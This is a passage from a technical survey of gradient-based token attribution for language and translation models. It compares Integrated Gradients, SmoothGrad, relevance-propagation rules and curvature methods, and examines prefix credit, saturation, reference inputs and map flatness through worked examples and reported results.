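Suppose a model computes $f = ab + 4c$, where $a = 2$ and $c = 1$ stand for two prompt tokens and $b = 3$ for a generated one. The output is 10, and Integrated Gradients from zero gives these scores:

| Token | Prefix eligible | Prefix held fixed |
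|---|---|---|
| $a$ (prompt) | 3 | 6 |
| $c$ (prompt) | 4 | 4 |
| $b$ (prefix) | 3 | 0 |

$a$ and $b$ share the credit for their product when both tokens are eligible, but when $b$ is fixed, $a$ gets all of it and overtakes $c$.

A common shortcut gives yet another result. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz) describes the usual way to explain an answer by its prompt, which is to score all the preceding tokens, set the scores of generated tokens to zero, and add up the rest. In the example, this leaves 3 for $a$ and 4 for $c$, a total of 7 for an output of 10, and $c$ still ranks first. Two Integrated Gradients maps that cover only the prompt can therefore have different top-ranked tokens, depending on whether the integration path included the generated prefix.

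"Fixed" applies only to the prefix's embeddings. The gradient still includes the prompt's effect on the internal vectors at the prefix positions, as in the earlier example of "Paris" and "Seine".

### Three explanations of one translation

Nguyen illustrates the choice with a model that is prompted to translate "The dog is black." into French and outputs "Le chien est noir."

| Output explained | Eligible tokens | Question |
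|---|---|---|
| "noir" | Prompt and prefix | Which tokens helped the model predict "noir"? |
| "noir" | Prompt | Which prompt tokens explain "noir", given "Le chien est"? |
| "Le chien est noir" | Prompt | Which prompt tokens explain the whole translation? |

When every token can receive credit, the credit for "noir" falls mainly on the prefix "Le chien est". Those words show that the sentence is in French, that its subject is a masculine noun and that an adjective is likely to come next. When the prefix is held fixed, the credit moves to "black", the word that determines which adjective it is.

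Fixing the prefix reduces the total to be attributed, as some invented probabilities show. Suppose "noir" has a probability of 0.96 with the real input, 0.04 when the prompt is empty but "Le chien est" is in place, and one in 100,000 when everything is empty. If the target score is the log-probability and the prefix can receive credit, the scores of the prompt and prefix tokens sum to 11.5. If the prefix is fixed, the scores of the prompt tokens sum to 3.2. The scores of "black" in the two maps are therefore parts of different totals.

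For the whole translation, the target score is the sum of the four words' log-probabilities, each computed given the words before it. The log-probability of "chien" is part of this score, and its embedding is part of the fixed context for "est" and "noir". One would expect "dog" to get credit through "chien", "black" through "noir", and "French" through all four words. The map adds these contributions together, so it cannot show which input word contributed to which output word.

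### Mistaking prefix credit for an irrelevant prompt

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for a mistake in reading maps that let the prefix receive credit. The mistake is to conclude that the prompt did not matter because most of the credit falls on the model's own earlier words. The map shows only which tokens helped with the next prediction. It doesn't show where the earlier words came from, or which part of the prompt mattered once they had been generated.

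His example is a summary with a hallucinated fact, one that the source document does not contain. The article reports a bridge closure in San Francisco without naming the bridge, but the summary begins "The Golden Gate Bridge". An attribution map for "Gate" gives nearly all the credit to "Golden", after which "Gate" was almost inevitable. Someone debugging the model could conclude from this map that the model invented the name without using the article. But the model made its mistake one token earlier, when it generated "Golden" right after "The", and a map for "Golden" may well point to "San Francisco" and "bridge" in the article.

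Nguyen's remedy is to let only the source document receive credit, hold fixed the summary up to the hallucination (the prefix), and explain the hallucinated text itself. This choice matters because a developer who sees credit on the prefix might change how the model generates text, but might examine a passage of the source if the credit falls there instead.

A source-only map can just as easily give the source too much credit, because it always ranks some source token highest, even if the source hardly mattered. If "Gate" has a probability of 0.98 with an empty article and 0.99 with the real one, the article's tokens together add about 0.01 to its log-probability. Inseq's default rescaling hides how small that total is, so readers need the unrescaled scores. A direct test is to remove the article, keep the prefix and see whether the model still predicts the word. *Dissecting Generation Modes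 for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) used this test on news summaries and found that the model needed no article to predict "Khan" after "Sadiq".

### How much credit the prefix takes

In the OLMoE experiment on short factual answers, Nguyen also measured how Integrated Gradients divides the credit for a generated token among all the tokens before it. The shares use absolute attribution, so a negative score counts as much as a positive score of the same size.

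| Part of the input | Average share |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

The system prompt contains standing instructions for the model, and the chat-template tokens mark the parts of a conversation. Much of the template's share falls on the marker that opens the sequence, a known attention sink, which is a position that collects attention without contributing content. Of the credit that goes to the other three parts, the prefix, which never had more than 15 tokens, has 45%, the question 39% and the system prompt 16%.

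These percentages come from one method on one model. They are also shares of the raw logit, so some of the credit may be for raising every logit. In longer answers, the prefix has more tokens that can receive credit, but the experiment did not test longer answers.

Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and ranked the prompt tokens again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the top-five lists overlapped by 0.56, so about two of the five tokens changed. At least with Integrated Gradients, then, the choice of which tokens can receive credit matters nearly as much as the choice of target score, which gave correlations of 0.47 to 0.62. Some of the change may again be numerical error. With the gradient norm or input × gradient, the correlation would have been exactly 1, because fixing the prefix does not change the prompt scores these methods give.

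### Adding the prefix to translation maps

Early gradient work on translation models scored only source words, and researchers judged the scores against human word alignments. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) pointed out in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* that this comparison ignores words that the model predicts from what it has already translated.

They extended gradient scores to the prefix. Their method adds a little random noise to the prefix embeddings, takes the gradient norm of the next token's probability, and averages over $N$ noisy copies $\hat y^{\,n}_{<t}$:

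$$\psi(y_i, y_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left\lVert \nabla_{y_i} P(y_t \mid \hat y^{\,n}_{<t}, x) \right\rVert$$

The method averages gradients over noisy copies of the embeddings, which smooths out gradients that are unusual at one exact point. The noise was scaled to 1% of each embedding's length. Ferrando and Costa-jussà applied the method to a six-layer German–English Transformer, using forced decoding of a reference translation that ends "I should like to begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report". "Begin" had the highest score for "by", and "thanking" strongly influenced "for". Earlier in the sentence, "ladies" scored highly for "gentlemen". The tokeniser split "Burtone" into three pieces, and the first scored highly for the second.

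All of these links are plausible, but they come from one sentence, and most could be guessed from grammar rules. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* later noted that the method also does not show how much the source and the prefix each contribute in total, because gradient norms do not add up to the prediction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà estimated this balance separately by adding noise to all the source embeddings, then to all the prefix embeddings, and measuring how much the output probability varied each time. The first piece of "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the source, and "gentlemen" depended heavily on the prefix.

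Their analysis of attention shows how a source-only map can mislead when a word depends on the prefix. Cross-attention weights over the source always add up to one, even when the source contains little relevant information. In those cases, the model put the weight on the final punctuation mark or the end marker, whose vectors were close to zero and so passed on almost no information. These tokens received more than half the attention for 49% of adpositions (words such as "of" and "by") but only 7% of numerals. Raw gradients don't have to add up to one, but source-only gradient scores have the same problem if they are rescaled to do so at every step.

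Sarti and colleagues give an example in which the prefix matters for finding an error. The translation model M2M-100 rendered "The teacher loses her job" in Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", with "zijn" (his) in place of "haar" (her). Input × gradient gave these scores for "zijn":

| Source word | Score | Prefix word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.21 | verliest (loses) | 0.18 |
| job | 0.10 | leraar (male teacher) | 0.13 |
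| loses | 0.07 | De (the) | 0.06 |
| The | 0.03 | | |
| teacher | 0.03 | | |

The source column alone is puzzling because the highest-scoring word is "her", which the model mistranslated as "zijn". The prefix column may help explain this, since the model had already chosen the masculine "leraar", which scores four times as high as "teacher". When Sarti and colleagues forced the gender-neutral "leerkracht" and the correct "haar", the score of the Dutch word for "teacher" rose by 0.18. They suggest that a bias towards masculine forms may be the cause. However, the scores are unsigned, so they cannot show whether "her" made "zijn" more or less likely.

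### When the prefix's share is informative

To compare how much the source and the prefix contribute to a prediction, we need scores that can be read as shares of a total. If the source contributes +5 and the prefix −4, the total is 1 and the source's share is 500%. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) avoids this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the top token's logit and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer so that the total stays constant. The paper uses a version that keeps only positive contributions, so the source's and prefix's shares are never negative and always add up to one.

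In an English–French model, the source's share of the credit, averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs, fell as the translation grew and dropped sharply for the end marker. This happens in a working model, so a large prefix share late in a sentence does not by itself indicate a problem. When Voita and colleagues replaced the prefix with fluent text from unrelated sentences, the source's share fell at every position, even with a prefix of a single token.

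*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* reports a similar drop with its own method, which uses no gradients. The experiment inserted an unknown-word marker into the prefix of a German–English model. A translation counted as a hallucination if its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from at least 20 without the marker to at most 3 with it. The source had little influence on the model's output during these hallucinations.

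These results are compatible with Nguyen's warning. Both experiments compared the source's share with its usual level in the same model, and both tampered with the prefix, so the researchers knew the cause in advance. A developer who has only a single attribution map for a suspicious word has no usual level to compare it with and doesn't know the cause. A useful check would be to compare the prefix's share for that word with its share at similar positions in translations known to be good.

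### Source alone, or source and prefix together

The argument for scoring only the source or prompt is that users supply it and can change it. If the model always picks the most probable token, the prompt also determines the prefix, so crediting "chien" for "noir" leaves open what led to "chien". Miglani and colleagues designed Captum's language-model functions for this use. Users choose tokens or longer segments of the prompt as the features to score, and the output is only the target.

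Ferrando and Costa-jussà, however, warn that scoring the source alone "might lead to an incomplete analysis". According to Inseq's documentation, an attribution map without the prefix "does not correctly reflect the overall input importance". Even so, Inseq leaves the prefix out by default for encoder-decoder models. Because decoder-only models have no separate source, Inseq always scores the whole preceding text for them. With its default settings, Inseq can therefore give the prefix no credit in an encoder-decoder model and a large share in a decoder-only model.

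Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that methods based on linear approximations, mostly designed for encoders, fail to capture how autoregressive generation works. They add second-order sensitivity to capture more of it. Nguyen treats this as a criticism of the scoring method that applies regardless of which tokens are eligible for credit.

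Nguyen argues that neither choice is right in general, because each answers a different question. That resolves the case of "noir", where one person may want to know about French grammar and another about the English adjective, but it does not fully justify source-only maps for the use their defenders have in mind. The defenders are right that the prompt determines the prefix, but a gradient computed with the prefix held fixed leaves out that influence, as it did for "Paris" and "Seine". Walker and Ewetz similarly object that source-only maps discard the influence of generated tokens on one another. They propose keeping the prefix's scores and passing them back, step by step, to the prompt tokens that influenced it, which matters most when the credit goes to a long chain of reasoning instead of the prompt.

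## Gradient saturation and what Integrated Gradients repairs

An attribution map can miss a word that was essential to the model's output, even when the target score is well chosen and the right tokens are eligible for credit. A gradient measures how the target score responds to a very small change in the input, and that response is close to zero wherever the score has levelled off, a condition called saturation.

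### Small gradients for important inputs

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens. An input $x$ sets the first token's logit to $10x$, and the second token's logit is always zero. Softmax then gives the first token a probability of $p = \sigma(10x)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. As $x$ moves from 0 to 1, $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99995. But the gradient of $p$ is $10p(1-p)$, which is only about 0.00045 at $x = 1$. Input × gradient therefore gives the input a score of about 0.00045, about a thousandth of the increase in $p$.

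How far this happens depends on the target score.

| $x$ | Probability | Gradient of probability | Gradient of log-probability | Gradient of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00005 | 0.00045 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 0.00045 | 10 |

The probability saturates both when the model is confident in the token and when it gives the token a probability near zero. The log-probability saturates only when the model is confident, because its gradient contains the factor $1-p$. The logit keeps the same slope throughout, since softmax comes after it. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) differentiates the logit for this reason. However, Srinivas and Fleuret object to raw logits because adding the same amount to every logit changes the map but not the predictions. The difference between the two logits avoids both saturation and this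 objection, and its gradient here is also 10 everywhere.

For a single output token, softmax saturation doesn't change the ranking of input tokens, because it shrinks all their gradients by the same factor. It causes problems when someone sums the attribution maps for several output tokens, or when the gradients are so small that rounding errors outweigh them.

Saturation inside the network can change the ranking, because it may flatten the response to one input but not another. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, although the output has risen from 0 to 1 since $x = 0$.

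A prompt could have the same effect if it contained two clues, either of which would have been enough. Let the clues be $a = b = 1$, and add a minor input $c = 1$:

$$f = \min(1, a + b) + 0.2c$$

The clues contribute 1 of the output's 1.2. But their gradients are zero and the gradient of $c$ is 0.2, so input × gradient ranks $c$ first. This can happen even if $f$ is a logit, because switching to logits removes only the saturation that softmax causes.

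### Integrated Gradients step by step

Integrated Gradients does not rely on the slope at one point. For one output token, the procedure is:

1. Fix the text generated so far, and choose a target score $f$ and a reference input $x'$.
2. Build $m$ inputs on the straight line from $x'$ to the real input $x$, at $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$ for $k = 1, \dots, m$.
3. Run the model forwards and backwards on each of them, and average the $m$ gradients.
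4. Multiply the average by $x - x'$, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products for each token.
5. Compare the total of all the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$, and use more points if the gap is large.

For $p = \sigma(10x)$ with a reference input of zero, the score should come to 0.49995.

| Points | Score | Share of the change missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00045 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.251 | 50% |
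| 10 | 0.375 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.437 | 12.5% |
| 50 | 0.475 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.487 | 2.5% |

With one point, the method is the same as input × gradient. More points help because some of them fall on the steep part of the curve near zero. It takes 50 points to bring the error down to the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues use as a guideline. The standard sum takes the gradient at the far end of each interval. Taking it in the middle instead would give 0.499 with only five points, though the midpoint rule works unusually well on this symmetrical curve.

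The method also corrects the ranking in the example with two clues. Along the path from zero, $a + b$ reaches 1 halfway. Each clue has a gradient of 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each scores 0.5, while $c$ scores 0.2. The scores sum to 1.2, as they should.

The ranking of input scores can stabilize with far fewer integration points than their total needs. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used Integrated Gradients to find words that an attacker had altered in news texts. The quality of the word ranking levelled off after about 25 points, although the overall detector kept improving up to 100. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of Earth-system models, compared the scores from $m$ points with those from $2m$. The maps from four and eight points correlated well, but the completeness gap at four points varied a lot between cases. Neither study involved generated text, but comparing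 $m$ with $2m$ points works for any model and, unlike the completeness check, tests the ranking directly.

Integrated Gradients can need far more points for language models. *XU-RS* (2026) integrated from 128 reference inputs, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. At 512 points per token, the full matrix for a 200-token answer would take 102,400 gradients.

### What the reference input stands for

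In the running example, the reference input was $x' = 0$, where the two tokens are equally likely. A reference of $x' = -1$ gives the same input a score of 0.9999, and a reference of $x' = 0.5$ gives it 0.0066. All three scores satisfy completeness, but each compares the real input with a different reference input.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference input with a target score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the whole output score. This suits probabilities but not log-probabilities, because a log-probability near zero means the model is already certain of the token at the reference input, which leaves nothing to explain. A logit of zero has no particular meaning. For log-probabilities and logits, it is more useful to check which tokens the model predicts from the reference input and how confidently.

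Even when the output is a probability, the reference input needs more than a low score. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an image altered very slightly so that a classifier gives "elephant" a score of zero. If that image is the reference, the attribution map may show traces of the alteration. They therefore also want the reference to contain no signal, like a black image.

Text has no obvious reference input. All-zero embeddings are the usual choice. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) prefers the embedding of a mask token, but ordinary chatbots have no mask token. GNN-VIEW uses the long-term average of each weather variable. The textual counterpart would be the average of all token embeddings, but that average corresponds to no word and the model has never received it as input. With a chatbot, the practical course is to compute the attribution map from several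 reference inputs and distrust any ranking that changes much between them.

### Which part of the path decides the scores

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, an early study of image classifiers, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that the flat part of the path often contributes more to the attributions than the part where the score changes, which the method is supposed to draw on. They split the path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise and compared the size of the attributions from the two parts, averaged over 2,500 images.

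| Model | Position of the split (0 = reference, 1 = real input) | Size of the later part relative to the earlier part |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 |

The flat stretch produced only 10% of the change in the logit but most of the attributions. This is possible because large positive and negative scores can cancel in the total. Suppose two inputs receive scores of 0.5 and 0.4 on the early part of the path, then 3.0 and −2.9 on the flat part. Their final scores, 3.5 and −2.5, correctly add up to 1.0, but the early part, where the model's prediction changed, contributed little to either.

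When Miglani and colleagues dropped the flat part of the path, the maps became more faithful in a deletion test. For Inception-v3, the gap between deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first and deleting the highest-ranked pixels first grew from 0.249 to 0.284. They also point out that using a probability as the target score can reduce the flat part's contribution, because the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks the gradients there. The saturation that makes a single gradient uninformative can therefore be useful in Integrated Gradients.

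In language models, the trouble seems to come from the end of the path near the baseline. Liu and colleagues examined a Llama 3.2 model that predicted a person was "liberal", mostly because of the word "Columbia". The plain gradient norm of the logit highlighted "Columbia", but Integrated Gradients with 20 points gave large scores to the first tokens instead. When the embeddings were at about 1% of their real length, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest positions, which act as attention sinks. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. Only the last point on the path corresponds to real text, so the average includes many gradients from inputs unlike anything in training.

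Normalisation layers probably add to the problem. They divide a vector by a measure of its size, so shrinking an embedding to 1% of its length barely changes the normalised vector but makes the layer's gradient about 100 times larger. Liu and colleagues also scored each token by the length of its vector of products, which prevents coordinates with opposite signs from cancelling. A signed sum might have reduced the effect.

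Their case study covers only one sentence, but their deletion test on six models and two datasets supports the same conclusion. Input × gradient clearly beat Integrated Gradients in 6 of the 12 combinations and clearly lost in one, translation with Gemma-3 4B. In the other five, the two were within 0.01 of each other. By contrast, *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models' outputs, reports that Integrated Gradients was more reliable than plain or noise-averaged gradients for both language models and vision-language models. We therefore can't assume that the averaging in Integrated Gradients helps with a given model without running a deletion test on that model.

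### Jumps in a mixture-of-experts model

Completeness holds only if the target score has no jumps along the path. Suppose $f = 2x$, plus 3 once $x$ passes 0.5. Between 0 and 1 the function rises by 5, but its slope is 2 on both sides of the jump. Integrated Gradients therefore gives $x$ an attribution of 2, and 60% of the change remains unattributed however many points the sum uses.

Mixture-of-experts models have jumps of this kind. In each such layer, a router scores the available sub-networks for every token and keeps only the best few, so a small change in an embedding can replace one sub-network with another. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* measures how much this matters in OLMoE-1B-7B, with the logit as the target score and all-zero embeddings as the reference input. The measure is the completeness residual, which compares the unattributed change with the total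 change over all generated tokens $t$:

$$\frac{\sum_t \left| \sum_i s_i^{(t)} - \big(f_t(x) - f_t(x')\big) \right|}{\sum_t \left| f_t(x) - f_t(x') \right|}$$

In one version, the router chose again at every point on the path. In the other, Nguyen froze the routing, so that every point used the sub-networks chosen for the real input. The medians over 60 questions were:

| Points | Routing recomputed | Routing frozen |
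|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

The recomputed version had a residual of 56% with 20 points, so going from 20 to 50 points greatly increased the residual. Freezing the routing lowered the residual on all 60 questions at 50 points and on 57 of them at 200. Short trials with Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral also gave large, erratic residuals when the routing was recomputed at every point.

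The comparison shows that the router causes much, but not all, of the error. Jumps alone would leave a fixed gap once there were enough points, but this gap rose and fell, so the sum had probably not converged. Even the frozen version missed 17% of the change at 200 points, more than three times the 5% guideline. Some of that may be rounding error, because the model ran in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Nguyen's code was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear function, which rules out a simple bug but not rounding errors in the large model.

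Freezing also means that the scores add up to the change in a modified model's output, because the real model would use different sub-networks for an empty input.

Factors other than jumps can also keep the residual large. Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a model that fills in masked text in an order that stays fixed during attribution. Its residual generally fell as the number of points grew, but the instruction-tuned version still had a residual of 13% at 2,048 points.

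A ranking can be good even when the residual is large, because completeness concerns only the sum of the attributions. On OLMoE, the residual correlated only weakly with results in deletion and insertion tests (−0.26 and −0.22).

### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad stays near the real input. It averages the gradients over many copies of the embeddings, each with random noise added, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did for the generated prefix. This helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move some copies back to the steep part of the curve. For $p = \sigma(10x)$ at $x = 1$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 raises the average gradient from 0.00045 to only 0.0014, while a standard deviation of 0.5 raises it to about 0.13.

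Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, found a large improvement in translation models. They computed input × gradient for the probability of each output word, matched that word to the source word with the highest score, and compared the pairs with human alignments. The table gives the error rates for German and English, with both translation directions combined.

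| Model | Without noise | With SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| Recurrent | 38.6 | 23.7 |
| Transformer | 77.4 | 29.0 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that the Transformer is so non-linear that a gradient at a single point gives little information about a word's wider effect. The cause of the errors must lie deeper in the network than the softmax, because softmax saturation shrinks all the source words' scores equally and so doesn't change which word scores highest. Part of the cause is specific to the signed product, since the average absolute gradient, which ignores sign, had an error rate of 43.7 without noise and 30.3 with it.

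Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 worked well, while 0.05 improved the maps too little and 0.3 made the alignments almost random. Ding and colleagues chose 0.15 using 30 sentences from the German–English test set itself, though the same value worked for French and Romanian. Comparing the maps with human alignments measures plausibility, so the lower error rates do not prove that the maps became more faithful.

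### Paths through real words

Another repair changes the path of Integrated Gradients to keep it closer to real text. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) builds the path from anchor words, which are real words whose embeddings lie roughly between the reference and the input word. It then adjusts each anchor so that every coordinate only increases or only decreases along the path, which leaves the points near real words but not exactly on them. The method beat Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine test settings. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) places evenly spaced points on the straight line and then finds the nearest words, so that the anchors do not bunch together.

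Any smooth path from the reference to the input satisfies completeness, but different paths give different scores. For $f = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the straight path from zero gives each input 3. If $a$ moves first while $b$ is still zero, $a$ gets 0 and $b$ gets 6. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. A path through real words uses more realistic inputs but lacks that guarantee.

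Enguehard's sequential method moves one word at a time and keeps the others at their real values, so every point on the path has at most one artificial word. However, this brings back the problem of redundant clues. In the example with $\min(1, a + b)$, moving $a$ from 0 to 1 while $b$ stays at 1 changes nothing, so $a$ gets zero, and so does $b$. Summing the signed attributions across a word's coordinates gives the change in output from replacing that word alone with the reference, which two forward passes can compute without gradients.

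### Rules for attention and normalisation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Voita and colleagues used to compare source and prefix, needs a rule for each type of layer that keeps the total credit constant, a property called conservation. Early versions had no suitable rules for some parts of a Transformer. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations are unreliable in Transformers.

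Normalisation can make input × gradient attributions cancel out. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its root mean square, 3.54, gives a first output of 0.85. The first coordinate supplies this value, but the divisor depends on both coordinates, so input × gradient assigns +0.54 to the first and −0.54 to the second, which sum to zero. Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the divisor as a constant, which assigns 0.85 to the first coordinate and 0 to the second.

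Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep this remedy and add rules for the other operations.

| Operation | What a gradient method does | AttnLRP rule |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Multiplies by the slope, which may be near zero | Passes all the credit to the single input |
| Product of two values | Credits each with the whole product | Gives each half |
| Normalisation | Differentiates the divisor too | Treats the divisor as a constant |
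| Softmax within attention | Multiplies by its slope | Uses a linear approximation and assigns the remainder to a constant term |

The rule for activation functions directly addresses saturation by passing credit back even where the slope is zero. For $ab$, the halving rule for products gives the same result as Integrated Gradients without needing a path. Applying these rules takes about as much computation as one ordinary gradient. However, the rule for the attention softmax does not remove saturation. When almost all the attention is on one token, almost no credit passes back to the scores that produced that attention.

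Achtibat and colleagues compared methods on three models, using logits for all the methods below. For LLaMA 2, they deleted tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area means a more faithful ranking. For the other two models, they counted how often the top-ranked token belonged to the correct answer in a question-answering dataset.

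| Method | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Input × gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Earlier rules (Ali and colleagues) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

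AttnLRP had the best result in every column, although a method that combines gradients with attention weights matched it on Flan-T5 and came close on Wikipedia with 9.79. Integrated Gradients did much better than input × gradient on LLaMA 2 but much worse on Flan-T5, the only encoder-decoder model. SmoothGrad, which worked very well on the small translation models, failed on Flan-T5 and did worse than random on Wikipedia. The question-answering columns measure plausibility, since they are based on the assumption that the model relied on the marked answer.

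Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because its rules depend on how the network is built. The rules may also be incomplete. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing versions for Transformers ignore positional encoding and so lose some of the relevance, which violates conservation.

### Adding curvature

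Pramanik and colleagues start from the observation that an input can matter even when its gradient is zero. Their method, HETA, therefore adds the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope itself changes. The score for input token $i$ is

$$s_i = M_i \,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$S_i$ estimates the curvature of the log-probability around the token's embedding. $I_i$ measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the method masks the token. $M_i$ is a weight based on how much attention flows from the token to the prediction. In the main experiments, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.5.

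The running example suggests that curvature contributes little in a saturated region. At $x = 1$, the log-probability has a slope of 0.00045 and a second derivative of −0.0045. An estimate using both gives a fall of 0.0027 when $x$ moves back to 0, but the true fall is 0.69. A long flat stretch has almost no slope or curvature. Curvature helps where the slope is zero but the function is bending, as at the top of a peak. The masking term makes a large change to the input, so it can detect the effect that both derivatives miss, unless a second clue makes the masked one redundant.

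In the reported tests, HETA scored far higher than the other methods. With GPT-J on texts with long-distance dependencies, it scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, compared with 1.87 for Integrated Gradients. Soft-NC measures how the output distribution shifts when the test perturbs the input according to the attribution scores. HETA's masking term already measures something similar, so the test favours HETA to some degree.

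A second test mixed a passage that answers a question with an irrelevant story. The score was the answer passage's share of the credit minus the story's share. With GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80 and Integrated Gradients scored −0.34. The paper defines the credit as adding up to 1, so HETA, which gives only positive credit, cannot score above 1. The published figures must be on a different scale, which makes the size of HETA's advantage hard to judge.

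Removing any of the three components made the results worse, but that does not show whether curvature helps with saturated predictions in particular. Calculating curvature also takes a lot of computation, and for Llama-3.1-70B, Pramanik and colleagues computed the second derivatives only in the last six layers.

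## Why attribution maps come out nearly uniform

Some attribution maps give almost every token in the prompt the same score. The same heatmap can appear whether the model drew on many tokens, as it should when it summarises an article, or relied on one or two whose influence the calculation obscured.

### Measuring flatness

Flatness measures treat a map as a set of shares. Someone takes absolute values if any scores are negative, then divides each score by the total, so that token $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the credit. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, applied normalised entropy to gradient norms:

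$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

The result is 1 if all $n$ tokens have equal shares and 0 if one token has everything. Simpler measures are the largest share divided by the mean share, and the combined share of the top $k$ tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, they give these values:

| Map | Entropy | Largest ÷ mean | Top-five share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores equal | 1.00 | 1 | 5% |
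| One token has 10%, the rest are equal | 0.97 | 10 | 14% |
| Random scores between 0 and 1 | 0.96 | 2 | 10% |
| One token has 50%, the rest are equal | 0.65 | 50 | 52% |

Entropy depends mostly on the many small scores, so a single clear peak in a long prompt can have little effect on it. Measured by entropy, a map in which one token has ten times the average share is flatter than a map of random numbers. The largest share is therefore worth reporting as well.

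### Adding maps for different output tokens

Suppose a model translates three words, and each output word depends mainly on a different source word. The three maps are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Each has an entropy of 0.58, but their sum, (1, 1, 1), has an entropy of 1.

The sum is correct because the translation as a whole used all three words equally. A faithful word-for-word translation should produce a flat map. If every output word had depended on the same source word, the sum would have peaked at that word. With signed scores, positive and negative values can also cancel, which can remove peaks.

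### Taking the length of a noisy vector

A gradient norm adds up squares over all the embedding dimensions, so positive and negative values cannot cancel. Suppose the gradient at every token contains random noise of about 0.1 in each of 768 dimensions, unrelated to what the token contributes. The noise alone has a length of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{768} = 2.77$. A token that also has a signal of length 1 scores about $\sqrt{1^2 + 2.77^2} = 2.95$, which is only 6% more than a token with noise alone.

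The noise also varies slightly in length from token to token, so some tokens with no signal score higher by luck. More dimensions make this worse:

| Dimensions | Score without signal | Score with signal | Tokens without signal that outrank it, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 768 | 2.77 | 2.95 | about 4 |
| 4,096 | 6.40 | 6.48 | about 22 |

Averaging several gradients makes the map less uniform only if the vectors are averaged before taking the length. With 768 dimensions, averaging 25 gradient vectors with independent noise and then taking the length changes the scores to 0.55 and 1.14. Averaging the 25 lengths instead leaves the scores at 2.77 and 2.95, because each length already includes its own noise. The formula that Ferrando and Costa-jussà used for the generated prefix averages lengths. Averaging lengths makes the ranking more reliable, because chance differences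 between tokens even out, but the map stays just as flat.

Input × gradient can avoid the problem if the signal points the same way as the token's embedding. With an embedding of length 1, the signal then contributes 1 to the dot product, while the noise adds or subtracts only about 0.1. If the signal is at right angles to the embedding, it contributes nothing to the dot product. Inseq's default loses this advantage because it takes the length of the vector of products instead of adding them up.

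### Rescaling gradients that are close to zero

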